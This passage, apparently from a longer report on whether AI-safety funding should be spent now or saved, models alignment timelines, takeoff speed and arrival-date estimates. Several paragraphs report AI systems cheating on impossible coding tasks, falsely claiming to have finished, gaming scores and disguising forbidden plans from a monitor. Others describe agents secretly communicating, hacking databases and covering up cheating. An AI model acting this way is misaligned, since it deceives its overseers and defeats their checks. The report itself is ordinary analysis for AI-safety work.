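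Other work gains from an early start. Ord includes checking whether a movement is working on the wrong problem, because changing course helps more the sooner it happens. He also includes education and better organisation, which make all later work more productive, and recruitment, since recruits can bring in others. He thought an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. If that is even roughly right, k is far above g and there is no reason to wait. But the growth stops once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and Ord warns that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

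Some research may also need an early start because it has to happen in stages. Hiring more builders doesn't let you put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and money saved until the last few years cannot buy a long series of results that depend on one another. Ord was less sure of this than of anything else in his essay, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

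In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on growth and direction, and leaving most of the specific research for later decades. He based this on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That decade has ended, and those dates are now 14 and 24 years away. Someone following his schedule would therefore be moving towards specific research by now, even if they had learned nothing new about AI since 2014. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date and that people should plan a portfolio of work that allows for this uncertainty.

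Field-building can pass Hanson's test if transformative AI is a few decades away. At McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year, technical staff would take about 12 years to grow tenfold (own calculation), so having ten times as many researchers by 2038 requires recruiting in 2026. If AI is more than a century away, as Hanson thought, the same effort would start with about ten times the lead time it needs. Hanson's test is good, but it can't settle whether to work now or wait without an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

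### Why an early arrival deserves extra weight

If transformative AI arrives in ten years, only people who work on alignment during those ten years can help. If it arrives in fifty, far more people will have had time to work on the problem, probably in a richer world, so one extra researcher today will have added little to the total. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that it can therefore be right to prepare for an early arrival even if a late one is much more likely.

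He assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is. It might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. Each doubling of the total work then has about the same chance of solving it, so the value of one more year of work is proportional to one divided by the total. He compares work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now (L, for later):

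value of S work / value of L work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of a given scenario, n is how relevant work done today would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done on it by the time AI arrives.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, for estimates. Their median answers were that transformative AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant if it arrived soon, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that extra work on the soon problem was about three times (3.3) as valuable as extra work on the later one. With the other two medians fixed, the soon problem would be the better choice as long as AI was at least a fifteenth as likely to arrive soon as later (own calculation).

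This comparison is between two kinds of work done today, so it does not directly show whether to save the money, but it suggests a value for m. If ten times as much work goes into the problem when AI arrives late, k and g both fall to a tenth. This is equivalent to multiplying m by ten, which lowers the threshold in the table from 71% to 20%.

A second model includes the effect of today's work on the size of the field. Cotton-Barratt assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially, so adding 1% to the work done so far adds 1% at every later date. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, not on the total at the end. The median estimate was three times as much on the later problem. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66, so in this model work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. He designed the two models to err in opposite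 directions and expected the truth to lie in between, with a weak case for more work on early arrival.

Cotton-Barratt's inputs were rough. He had eight answers for the relative probability, but each of the other numbers came from five people who had not discussed it. The first model's ratio is about 0.12 with the lowest answers and about 150 with the highest (own calculations). The gap in total work may also have narrowed. The main philanthropic funders expected to give about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, so somebody who prepares for an early arrival now works alongside many more people than in 2015. On the other hand, Cotton-Barratt's 20-year period ends in 2035, and most of it has already passed.

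### Whether there is anything useful to do yet

Working now is worthwhile only if people can do useful alignment work before the AI exists. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputed Hanson's view of this in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview* (2019). He agreed that there would be even more to do later, but said he could list dozens of open problems where people were already making progress and where more research towards AGI would not help much. One was how to specify what it means for an AI to limit its impact or follow norms. Others depended on how people would build AGI, such as how to make it safe if it used algorithms similar to the human brain's. Work on that problem assumes a particular design, and Hanson would expect most such assumptions to turn out wrong.

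Byrnes's better argument is that today's AI research influences which AGI architecture people end up with, and some architectures will be harder to control than others. While a line of research is still decades from success, a good argument that it would lead to dangerous AGI might persuade people to try another. Once working code is on the internet, it is much too late to persuade everyone not to run it. Hanson allowed for such early choice points in principle, but Byrnes thought people were already passing them.

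Byrnes also doubted that seeing a problem is enough to solve it. He imagined AI improving gradually over a decade or two while the accidents got worse each year. People would have plenty of ideas for preventing them, but none would work without making the AI less useful. If AGI takes N years to build and making it safe takes N + 5 years, people who wait for the problem to appear will be too late even if it appears gradually. In the model, g is then low even if AI arrives late, because the money comes too late to fund the years of research the solution needs.

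The concrete failures that Hanson wanted to wait for have since appeared. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites tests in which developers gave their released models impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Researchers can reproduce failures like these, change the training and measure the result. Hanson said in 2019 that it was a fine time to work on actual problems such as deepfakes, so he should not object to this kind of alignment research, even if AGI is a century away.

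The incidents of 2026 took place outside such tests. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents communicated secretly through message boards, violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. The article is sceptical of predictions of doom and finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but it still describes reason for concern. Volition hardly matters for deciding when to work, because either way engineers have a real system that did something harmful and can investigate why.

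Still, the incidents also support Hanson's expectation that problems will first appear on a survivable scale. They are a good reason to work on the faults of present AI, but they weaken the claim that nobody will get a warning. They also don't show how much a fix for today's models will help with transformative AI. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely deploy a very advanced AI in a dangerous situation to see what it does, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over. Much of the work should carry over if transformative AI is a more capable version of present systems, but k could be close to zero if it works on other principles.

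### The cost of a false alarm

Hanson thinks early warnings can do harm by teaching people to ignore later ones. In his interview he compared AI risk to space colonisation, whose enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that its time has come. People have learned to ignore them and may still ignore them when the time does come. Warnings about robots go back even further.

In the model, a false alarm lowers k. It could even make k negative if today's work left the public so tired of the subject that later researchers found it harder to get people to listen. With g at 3, m at 1 and k at −1, the timing threshold rises to 80% (own calculation).

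How much credibility the field loses if AGI does not arrive soon depends on what people claim. Hanson distinguished between saying that a pipe could break and saying that it will break soon, since only the second damages credibility if the pipe holds. Byrnes replied that nearly everything he read in favour of AGI safety work made clear that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. But he also called it an open secret that many people who worked on it full-time thought AGI was fairly likely within 10 or 20 years, or at least within their lifetimes. If the public mostly hears those private estimates, careful wording in the papers will not protect the field much.

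Fear of looking foolish can also keep people from doing worthwhile work. Cotton-Barratt observed that someone who prepares for an event with a 1% probability will, in most of the other 99% of cases, seem in hindsight to have prepared for something that was never going to happen. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look that way. He thought this reluctance probably left too few people preparing for transformative AI to arrive early, and that the field could guard against sounding overconfident.

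Keeping quiet also has drawbacks, as one of Hanson's examples shows. He said that computer security experts give cautious and roughly accurate warnings, without a crowd of fans to exaggerate them, and that most firms ignore them because they have more urgent business. He also granted that the crowd around AI risk had helped to bring in money and attention. The damage from false alarms comes more from publicity than from research. A team that tests models for deception and publishes the results will not have raised a false alarm even if transformative AI takes another century.

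### Waiting for AI to do the work

A newer argument for waiting is that AI will soon do alignment research for much less money. Someone who saves now could then buy far more of it, and g might be well above 3. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI can already do this research. The study came partly from Anthropic, whose models did the research.

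Chen and colleagues chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the method had closed. It combined three to five tests, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

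For all ten faults, the top method improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

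An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher was paid $150 an hour, but the ratio of these rates, about 37, is not necessarily g. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips used to train the models, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 (own calculations). The agents' main advantage was being able to test hundreds of ideas without getting tired.

In a test closer to real use, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. The result probably overstates Sonnet 5's success, because it had been working to raise the score on this same audit. The audit also covers only the ten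 faults.

These results make waiting look better for one type of research, in which people already know what the fault is and how to measure it. But the agents relied heavily on earlier work by researchers, who had identified the faults and built tests for them. 98% of the agents' methods against sycophancy built on an approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review in one run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though a single run is weak evidence.

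Cheap AI labour may raise k as well as g, because a good test built in 2026 becomes more valuable once thousands of agents can use it. Suppose automation raises g to 30, with m at 10. The timing threshold is 75% if today's work is nearly worthless by then (k = 0.5), and 33% if the agents need it (k = 25; own calculations).

The study provides little evidence about problems that nobody has a good test for. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make experiments slow. Alignment could then progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

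Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI think automated research could fail on these harder problems without anyone noticing, even if the AI is not trying to sabotage it. Somebody has to decide whether a large body of experiments shows that the next AI is safe, and human judgement on such questions is often wrong. Training the AI to win human approval would remove the errors that people notice and leave the ones they miss. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Later work would expose the error in most fields, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous AI before that happened.

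Chen and colleagues caught their agents breaking the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents disguised a forbidden plan to pass review. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the count includes only what the monitor found, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

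If AI researchers become good and cheap shortly before transformative AI arrives, a donor who waits might still be able to spend the savings in time. The two-period model rules this out by assuming that savings are worth nothing if AI arrives early. If they are worth s instead, working now is better when

p/(1 − p) > (g − k)/(m − s)

as long as s is smaller than m. With m at 10, k at 0.5 and g at 3, the threshold rises from 20% to 33% if s is 5, and to 56% if s is 8 (own calculations). If s is as high as m and g is above k, waiting is better at any p.

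Donors therefore have good reason to postpone routine work on well-measured faults, since AI may soon do it for them and people can check the results. They have much less reason to postpone work on new tests or on ways to check research done by AI. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two methods for this checking. One is to train AI on research people can judge, then predict how it will behave on research they cannot. The other is to break a hard judgement into parts people can check. Neither is ready, and donors who save their money will not be able to buy trustworthy research from AI until one of these methods works.

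## How sudden progress, takeoff speed and arrival date change the answer

Two people can agree that transformative AI is on average 200 years away and still disagree about whether anyone should work on alignment now. One expects a single breakthrough that could come in any year. The other expects it to take many small advances, most of which nobody has made yet, and so thinks transformative AI is much less likely in the next ten years.

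### One large step or many small ones

Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean the extent to which progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. He estimates an average wait of two centuries for AI, which implies a half-percent chance each year only in the extreme case where AI arrives in one all-or-nothing step. He told AI Impacts that this chance would be high enough to justify doing something, since AI could arrive next year. If the steps are smaller, the arrival date varies less around the mean. AI might then take 10% more or less than two centuries, so nobody would need to worry about it arriving next year.

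A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose people have to complete n equal stages in order, and transformative AI arrives when the last one ends. Each stage lasts a random time, s years on average, with the same chance of ending in any year. The probability of arrival within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−a) × [1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(n−1)/(n−1)!], where a = t/s

The part after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than n stages end in time. With one stage, the formula reduces to the constant hazard rate. The table gives the ten-year probability when no stage has ended yet (own calculations).

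| Average total wait | One stage | Two stages | Ten stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 4.9% | 0.47% | about 1 in 6 billion |
| 20 years | 39% | 26% | 3.2% |

The break-even probability for one more researcher-year was about 0.9%, assuming a conditional risk of 10%. If the average wait is 200 years, the probability of arrival within ten years is well above that with one stage but below it with two. Hanson's "10% more or less" would require about 100 stages (own calculation), which makes arrival within ten years practically impossible.

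On the 20-year path with ten stages, the ten-year probability rises from 3.2% at the start to 24% after three stages, 56% after five and 96% after eight. A donor with a timing threshold of 20% should wait at the start of this path and begin work after the third stage. Even on the 200-year path, the probability is 39% when only the last stage remains (own calculations). If progress is smooth, people need to measure how far along they are, because they can learn little about the next decade from the average length of the whole path.

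Hanson made the same point about being halfway. If it has taken many decades to get that far, the second half is very unlikely to take five years. He thought people could tell roughly that they were not almost there, and he relied on the judgment of researchers with long and broad experience of AI, who said in 2019 that they were not close. He thought people with less experience see an impressive demonstration and forget how many simplifying assumptions made it possible. In the 1960s, for example, some people expected that a machine that could play chess would be able to do anything.

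But this reassurance depends on knowing which stage we are in. If there are ten stages, each taking 20 years on average, and we are equally likely to be in any of them, the ten-year probability is 5%, about the same as for a single leap with a mean of 200 years (own calculation). In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, Byrnes doubted that anyone knows the stage. He had heard many prestigious experts, none of whom had built an AGI, list the steps that remain, and they all listed different ones.

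The model is crude because real stages differ in length. AI that speeds up AI research could make the later stages shorter than the early ones, which would make it easier to mistake a late stage for an early one.

### The argument from fast takeoff

Sudden jumps in progress before human-level AI affect when it arrives, and how progress continues afterwards affects whether people still have time to react. In Yudkowsky's Foom scenario, only work done before takeoff counts, and people have to do it early because nobody can predict when takeoff will begin.

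The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a mechanism for this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, summarises it in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to rise after AI reaches human level, first because success attracts money and then because the AI does more of the work itself. After a point he calls crossover, the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and each gain makes the next one faster. Recalcitrance may also fall, since a project can buy more hardware and the AI can read everything people have written. He concludes that takeoff will probably last minutes to days, or months to years, though he does not rule out decades.

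If he is right about the shortest of these, waiting for a warning is a bad plan, because the warning would arrive at the same time as the catastrophe. That doesn't mean everyone has to start at once. At a risk of half a percent a year, a donor who waits 20 years has a nearly 10% chance of being too late, which may be acceptable if the money will do three times as much good by then. But the risk over the following 20 years would be the same, and the donor would never see a sign that it was time to stop waiting. The donor therefore needs a spending schedule that doesn't depend on seeing the danger approach.

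In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) thinks many critics missed the book's main point by listing what AI could not yet do. Bostrom claimed that the problem is hard enough to justify serious research even if highly intelligent AI is decades away. That claim is about how long the research takes, and it could be true at any takeoff speed.

Grace does not think Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff succeeds. She thinks its most controversial step is the claim that heavy investment around human level either produces explosive growth by itself or soon brings the AI to crossover. Suppose, in her example, that Google's search engine became 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching. The company would save 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast, which is not explosive growth. Google would reach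 crossover only if its products did nearly everything its employees need done.

She also looked at renewable energy to check whether more effort speeds up progress. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, but she found surprisingly little sign of this in the technologies' performance. This is one example from another field, so it shows only that the link can be weak. A commenter on her post asked why an AI that could read very fast would reach human level before reading most of the internet. Developers do train large language models on enormous amounts of text from the start, so this source of sudden growth is largely used up before takeoff begins.

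Bengio, quoted by Brundage, raised a different doubt. He suggested that AI research might stall because of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence also faces, and that this might explain why whales and elephants, with their bigger brains, are not superintelligent. Recalcitrance would then rise steeply just when Bostrom's argument depends on it staying low.

Bostrom also suggested that AI might jump from well below human level to far above it if researchers had been missing only one key insight. In the stage model, this means that only one stage remains. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the idea grossly implausible, given 60 years of slow but steady progress and the complexity of human intelligence. Steady progress is decent evidence against a single missing insight, but researchers usually don't know how many insights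 they are missing.

### How lumpy is AI progress?

In a blog post on lumpiness, Hanson expects change to be rapid once AI can replace almost all human workers. But he disputes that one project will get far ahead of the rest of the world, which he thinks would require unusually lumpy progress.

This distinction affects what alignment work can achieve. If a single AI will dominate, it may be enough to design that AI so its values stay fixed. If thousands of AIs have similar abilities, Hanson argues, keeping all their values from drifting would take strong global governance, which he does not expect soon. So f, the share of the risk that technical work removes, could be lower in Hanson's scenario even if the work succeeds.

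Hanson's main evidence on lumpiness is citations. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution is nearly the same in most disciplines. A few papers get far more citations than the rest, but they account for a fairly small fraction of the total. Hanson reasons that bigger advances attract more citations, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should have an unusually unequal distribution. He expected recent machine learning to have a distribution like that of other fields, and said he would change his mind if it did not.

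His second argument comes from the history of technology. He recalls that in a series of the best locomotives at each date from about 1800, the biggest jumps in speed or efficiency were a small part of the total improvement. Large insights also tend to need many small ones before they work, which makes their effect more gradual.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson about sudden AI progress. This DeepMind Go program learned only by playing against itself and became superhuman in three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky points out that it did better after discarding everything people had learned about Go over centuries, although Hanson had expected a lack of accumulated knowledge to hold AI back. It was also simpler than its predecessors and did not depend on components from many companies. In about two years, Go programs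 had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without an AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky concedes that Go is a closed system suited to self-play, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI.

Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not change estimates of how large earthquakes usually are by much. Two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. He told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a lump, but no bigger than others in 70 years of computing.

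The citation evidence is weaker than it looks. Hanson mentions that citations might follow the rank of an advance within its field instead of its size, which would make the curve look the same in every field, however lumpy the underlying progress was. He thinks this is unlikely, but it would explain why the curve is so similar in such different fields. Citations also leave out advances that companies keep secret.

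Byrnes adds that the same statistics hold in mathematics and engineering, where sudden advances do happen. The Poincaré conjecture went unproved for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. He built on ideas from the 1980s, so in hindsight the progress was gradual, but nobody knew beforehand whether those ideas would work or how many steps were left. The Wright brothers likewise surprised people who had no idea how close powered flight was.

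A reader of Hanson's post offered the atomic bomb as another example. Many small improvements added nothing to any weapon's yield until the first working bomb released the equivalent of about 22,000 tonnes of TNT. Gradual research can therefore produce a sudden effect. The bomb's designers knew roughly how much work remained, but most outsiders did not. Whether transformative AI surprises people may depend more on how much of the progress they can see than on how large each advance is.

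Large language models have since provided some evidence for each side. Hanson thought intelligence came from having many tools, each useful for a limited range of tasks, yet one general method now produces systems that write software, translate and answer exam questions. But the models improved over many releases, and several companies have stayed close to the front. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson separates the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks, which Eric Drexler had discussed in a report on AI as a collection of separate services. Language models suggest that tasks are lumpier than Hanson's or Drexler's argument requires, but they don't show that innovation is.

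### Why a slow takeoff may still be too fast

Even if Hanson is right and problems appear gradually, this helps only if people have enough time left to solve them. Say the first serious accident happens in 2038 and transformative AI arrives in 2046. If alignment takes 15 years of research in which each result depends on the one before, the work would have to start by 2031 to finish in time, and people who started at the accident would finish in 2053, seven years too late.

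Nobody knows the dates in advance, but the stage model can include that uncertainty. If a clear warning comes at the end of the sixth of ten stages on the 20-year path, people have eight years left on average. The table shows the chance of finishing the research before AI arrives (own calculations).

| Years of research needed | Chance if people start at the beginning of the path | Chance if they start at the warning |
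|---|---|---|
| 2 | nearly 100% | 98% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 76% |
| 10 | 97% | 27% |
| 15 | 78% | 6% |

In 2014, Ord guessed that research which has to happen in stages needs a head start of a couple of years at most. If so, waiting for the warning does almost no harm. But if Byrnes is right that the safety research could take longer than building AGI itself, waiting is close to giving up. Whether to wait depends mainly on how long the research takes when more money can't speed it up, and neither of them had much evidence about that.

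The warning may also never come. Byrnes thought a takeoff of weeks or months was reasonably likely, because one version of an AI might be able to use resources that the previous version could not, such as existing software, human knowledge, spare computing power and people's cooperation. He noted that even Christiano, who is known for expecting a slow takeoff, gave a fast one a 30% chance. If a fast takeoff would give no useful warning, that 30% lowers the chance of finishing five years of research after a warning from 76% to 53% (own calculation).

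A slow takeoff helps greatly because researchers can use AI nearly as capable as the AI they are worried about. If that AI tripled their speed from the warning onwards, 15 years of research would take five, and the chance of finishing in time would rise from 6% to 76%. This works only if people can check what the AI produces.

Institutions need time as well. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI-driven change will force the world to handle several major challenges much faster than its institutions were designed for, leaving no time by default for long deliberation or slow trial and error. A technical method ready a month before takeoff may be of little use if regulators and companies need two years to adopt it.

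### Which arrival date to prepare for

The table treats the research as a single activity, but people have to choose what to work on, and the best choice depends on when transformative AI arrives. Outreach to school pupils is nearly useless if it arrives next year, while a detailed plan for using existing safety methods may be out of date if it arrives in twenty years. Many people who work on AI risk favour preparing for the earliest dates, because few others are doing so and they think an early arrival would be more dangerous.

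Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, challenges that view. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development, which are the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is and asks how much good a person could do if that date turned out to be right. For work against an AI takeover, this leverage is

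reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if AI does not take over

Cotton-Barratt compared early and late arrival by how relevant and how neglected the work would be. Taylor and MacAskill add that the future may be worth more after one arrival date than after another. For each date, they estimate the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly everything. They multiply this by the chances of avoiding other catastrophes, of good enough values having influence, and of people not going wrong later when they reflect on those values or combine them. A result of 1 would mean that a nearly ideal future was certain.

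| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both give 2035 the highest value. An arrival in 2027 would probably mean a faster takeoff, with more risk that a small group seizes power. By 2045 the world would have had longer to prepare, but both think China would be about as likely as the United States to lead. They expect a higher risk of concentrated power if China leads.

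By Taylor's estimates, work aimed at AI arriving in 2027 has to reduce takeover risk by 29% more than the same effort aimed at 2035 to do as much good. By MacAskill's, it has to reduce the risk by 54% more. If the 2035 work would lower the risk by one percentage point, the 2027 work would need to lower it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill). For work aimed at 2045 rather than 2035, the note puts the extra reduction needed at 93% for Taylor and 58% for MacAskill. The 93% looks like an arithmetic error, because Taylor's four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, which would make the figure 75% (own calculation).

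Taylor and MacAskill think that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject and can start immediately may well achieve more than the marginal effort aimed at 2027. If AI comes that soon, there will be more risk left to remove, fewer people working on it, and no time to train others. A funder, however, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, whereas by 2035 there would be time to build organisations and perhaps to hire large numbers of AI researchers. The note therefore advises people who can do the work themselves to concentrate on the earlier dates, and funders on dates closer to 2035. By October 2026, the end of 2027 was less than 15 months away, so this advice helps newcomers very little.

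Taylor and MacAskill describe several of their numbers as guesses they cannot fully explain, and say they could have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day. They consider it more important to include the value of the future in the calculation than to get these figures right. Even that point matters mainly to people who care about the far future. Someone who counts only people alive today has about as many lives to save in 2027 as in 2035, so the 29% and 54% margins nearly disappear. The earlier date then looks better for anyone who can reduce the risk more if AI comes soon.

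Comparing arrival dates also requires multiplying the leverage a researcher would have at each date by the probability of that date. Suppose a researcher could remove twice as much takeover risk if AI arrives in 2027 as if it arrives in 2035. Preparing for 2027 is then the better choice if arrival in 2027 is at least 65% as likely as arrival in 2035, using Taylor's figures, or at least 77% as likely, using MacAskill's (own calculations).

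Taylor and MacAskill also think the takeover risk is probably higher if AI arrives early. They think an early arrival would tend to bring a faster takeoff, because AI can speed up software research before it can speed up the design and manufacture of chips. A faster takeoff leaves less time to use weaker, trusted AI to control stronger AI. However, early AI would probably be trained on human text, and it may be easier to teach human values to such AI than to AI that learned by winning strategy games. A donor should therefore set r to the risk conditional on arrival within the planning period, not the average over all dates.

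### Planning without a date

It is hard to choose one date to prepare for because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. In "Broad Timelines", published in March 2026, Ord gives a median of 2038 and an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from the time of writing. He defines transformative AI as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

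He thinks everyone's distribution should be about this wide, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and many are very uncertain themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI soon, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance of this happening by then, and a 10% chance of it taking more than 25 years. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after. Planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring nearly two thirds of the probability.

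Ord rejects waiting until the date becomes clearer, because he expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is upon us, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible. This claim is stronger than the stage model supports, since people who could measure progress well would see the probability rise before transformative AI arrived. But they would need to agree on how to measure progress, and the experts Ord cites disagree despite having much the same evidence.

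His first recommendation is to hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI risk may do too much, and could end up betting everything on an early date.

Ord's own example of long-term work is writing a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence. He had thought it was too late to start another, but then noticed that he gave transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI arriving first. The best option is often several times better than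 the next, so it can remain the best even after a fairly large discount.

Ord also says that work done now is more valuable because few people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Quick projects get the same advantage immediately, so a slow project has to be more valuable than they are. Founding a field can be, because it attracts people who would otherwise have done something else. When Ord met Allan Dafoe around 2016, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance. Ten years later, it had hundreds of practitioners.

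The later AI arrives, the less the world will resemble today's. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. By 2035, other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what the public wants from regulation. Ord therefore advises people preparing for later dates to rely less on the details of current AI and on the people now in charge. Work that relies less on these has a higher k in the two-period model.

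His distribution is also wide enough that it doesn't settle whether to work now or wait. A 20% chance within five years and a median of 2038 imply a ten-year probability of roughly 40% (own interpolation). That is above the 20% timing threshold for work that is ten times as valuable if AI arrives early, but well below the 71% threshold for work with no such advantage. A donor could reasonably fund the first kind of work now and save money to fund the second later.

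Different people can also plan for different arrival dates. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, agrees with Ord about the uncertainty and thinks that in principle everyone should weigh how their actions would turn out across all possible dates. But he thinks staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, and high-school students on later dates, even if they all assign the same probabilities. Someone already running a safety team can do far more to prepare for arrival in 2027 than a student who will not finish training until 2035.

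## How to estimate the probability of transformative AI

Hanson's timeline implies a ten-year probability of at most 5%, while Ord's implies roughly 40%. The gap comes partly from differences in how people turn the evidence into a probability, and partly from disagreement about who has the burden of proof.

### The burden of proof

Many people first react to forecasts of transformative AI by saying that such a wild claim needs very strong evidence. Karnofsky had the same reaction, and in *Forecasting transformative AI* he tries to explain it. He thinks people usually call a claim "too wild" when a simple way of looking at it makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a founder who expects her startup to be the next Google may have no obvious flaw in her plan, but almost no startups become Google. Her starting probability is therefore very low, and she needs strong enough evidence to raise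 it.

Karnofsky defined transformative AI as systems that can automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. He put its probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He also gave a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, which is much harder to defend. If humanity's past and future add up to between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, the starting probability that any one of them is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

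He replies that people with a long future ahead of them are living near its beginning, and that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the time before. He thinks this justifies starting from a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Raising that to 15% would require the remaining evidence to be about 176 times as likely if this is the most important century as if it is not (own calculation). That would take very strong evidence, but the case for alignment work depends on the much smaller claim that transformative AI may arrive within about ten years.

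A very low probability also needs evidence. The break-even probability for one more researcher-year is 0.9%, and anyone who puts p below that must be more than 99% sure that neither present methods nor anything that replaces them will produce transformative AI within ten years.

In his AI Impacts interview, Hanson asked people who expect AGI soon whether they would still expect it if they could see the field only from outside. He pointed to earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, each with demonstrations that impressed people at the time as much as AlphaGo did. On Karnofsky's account, by contrast, only one wave of overconfident forecasts failed. He cites a review which found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards expected such AI in the medium term. The boom of the early 1980s was about commercial software for narrow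 tasks.

Hanson also asked whether the arguments should convince people outside AI. That is a reasonable test, since most donors and governments are outsiders, but it can't be the only one. Outsiders may not have seen the best evidence, and Karnofsky objects that a rule against believing anything that sounds wild would mislead people who actually lived in an exceptional century.

### Base rates

The method that uses the least information about AI starts from how long people have tried to build AGI without success. Davidson developed it at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that he treats the search for AGI as a series of trials. Each failed trial lowers the estimated chance that the next one succeeds.

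Suppose each year is one trial and the chance of success in the first year was 1/N. After n years of failure, the probability of success within the next m years is

P = m / (n + m + N − 1)

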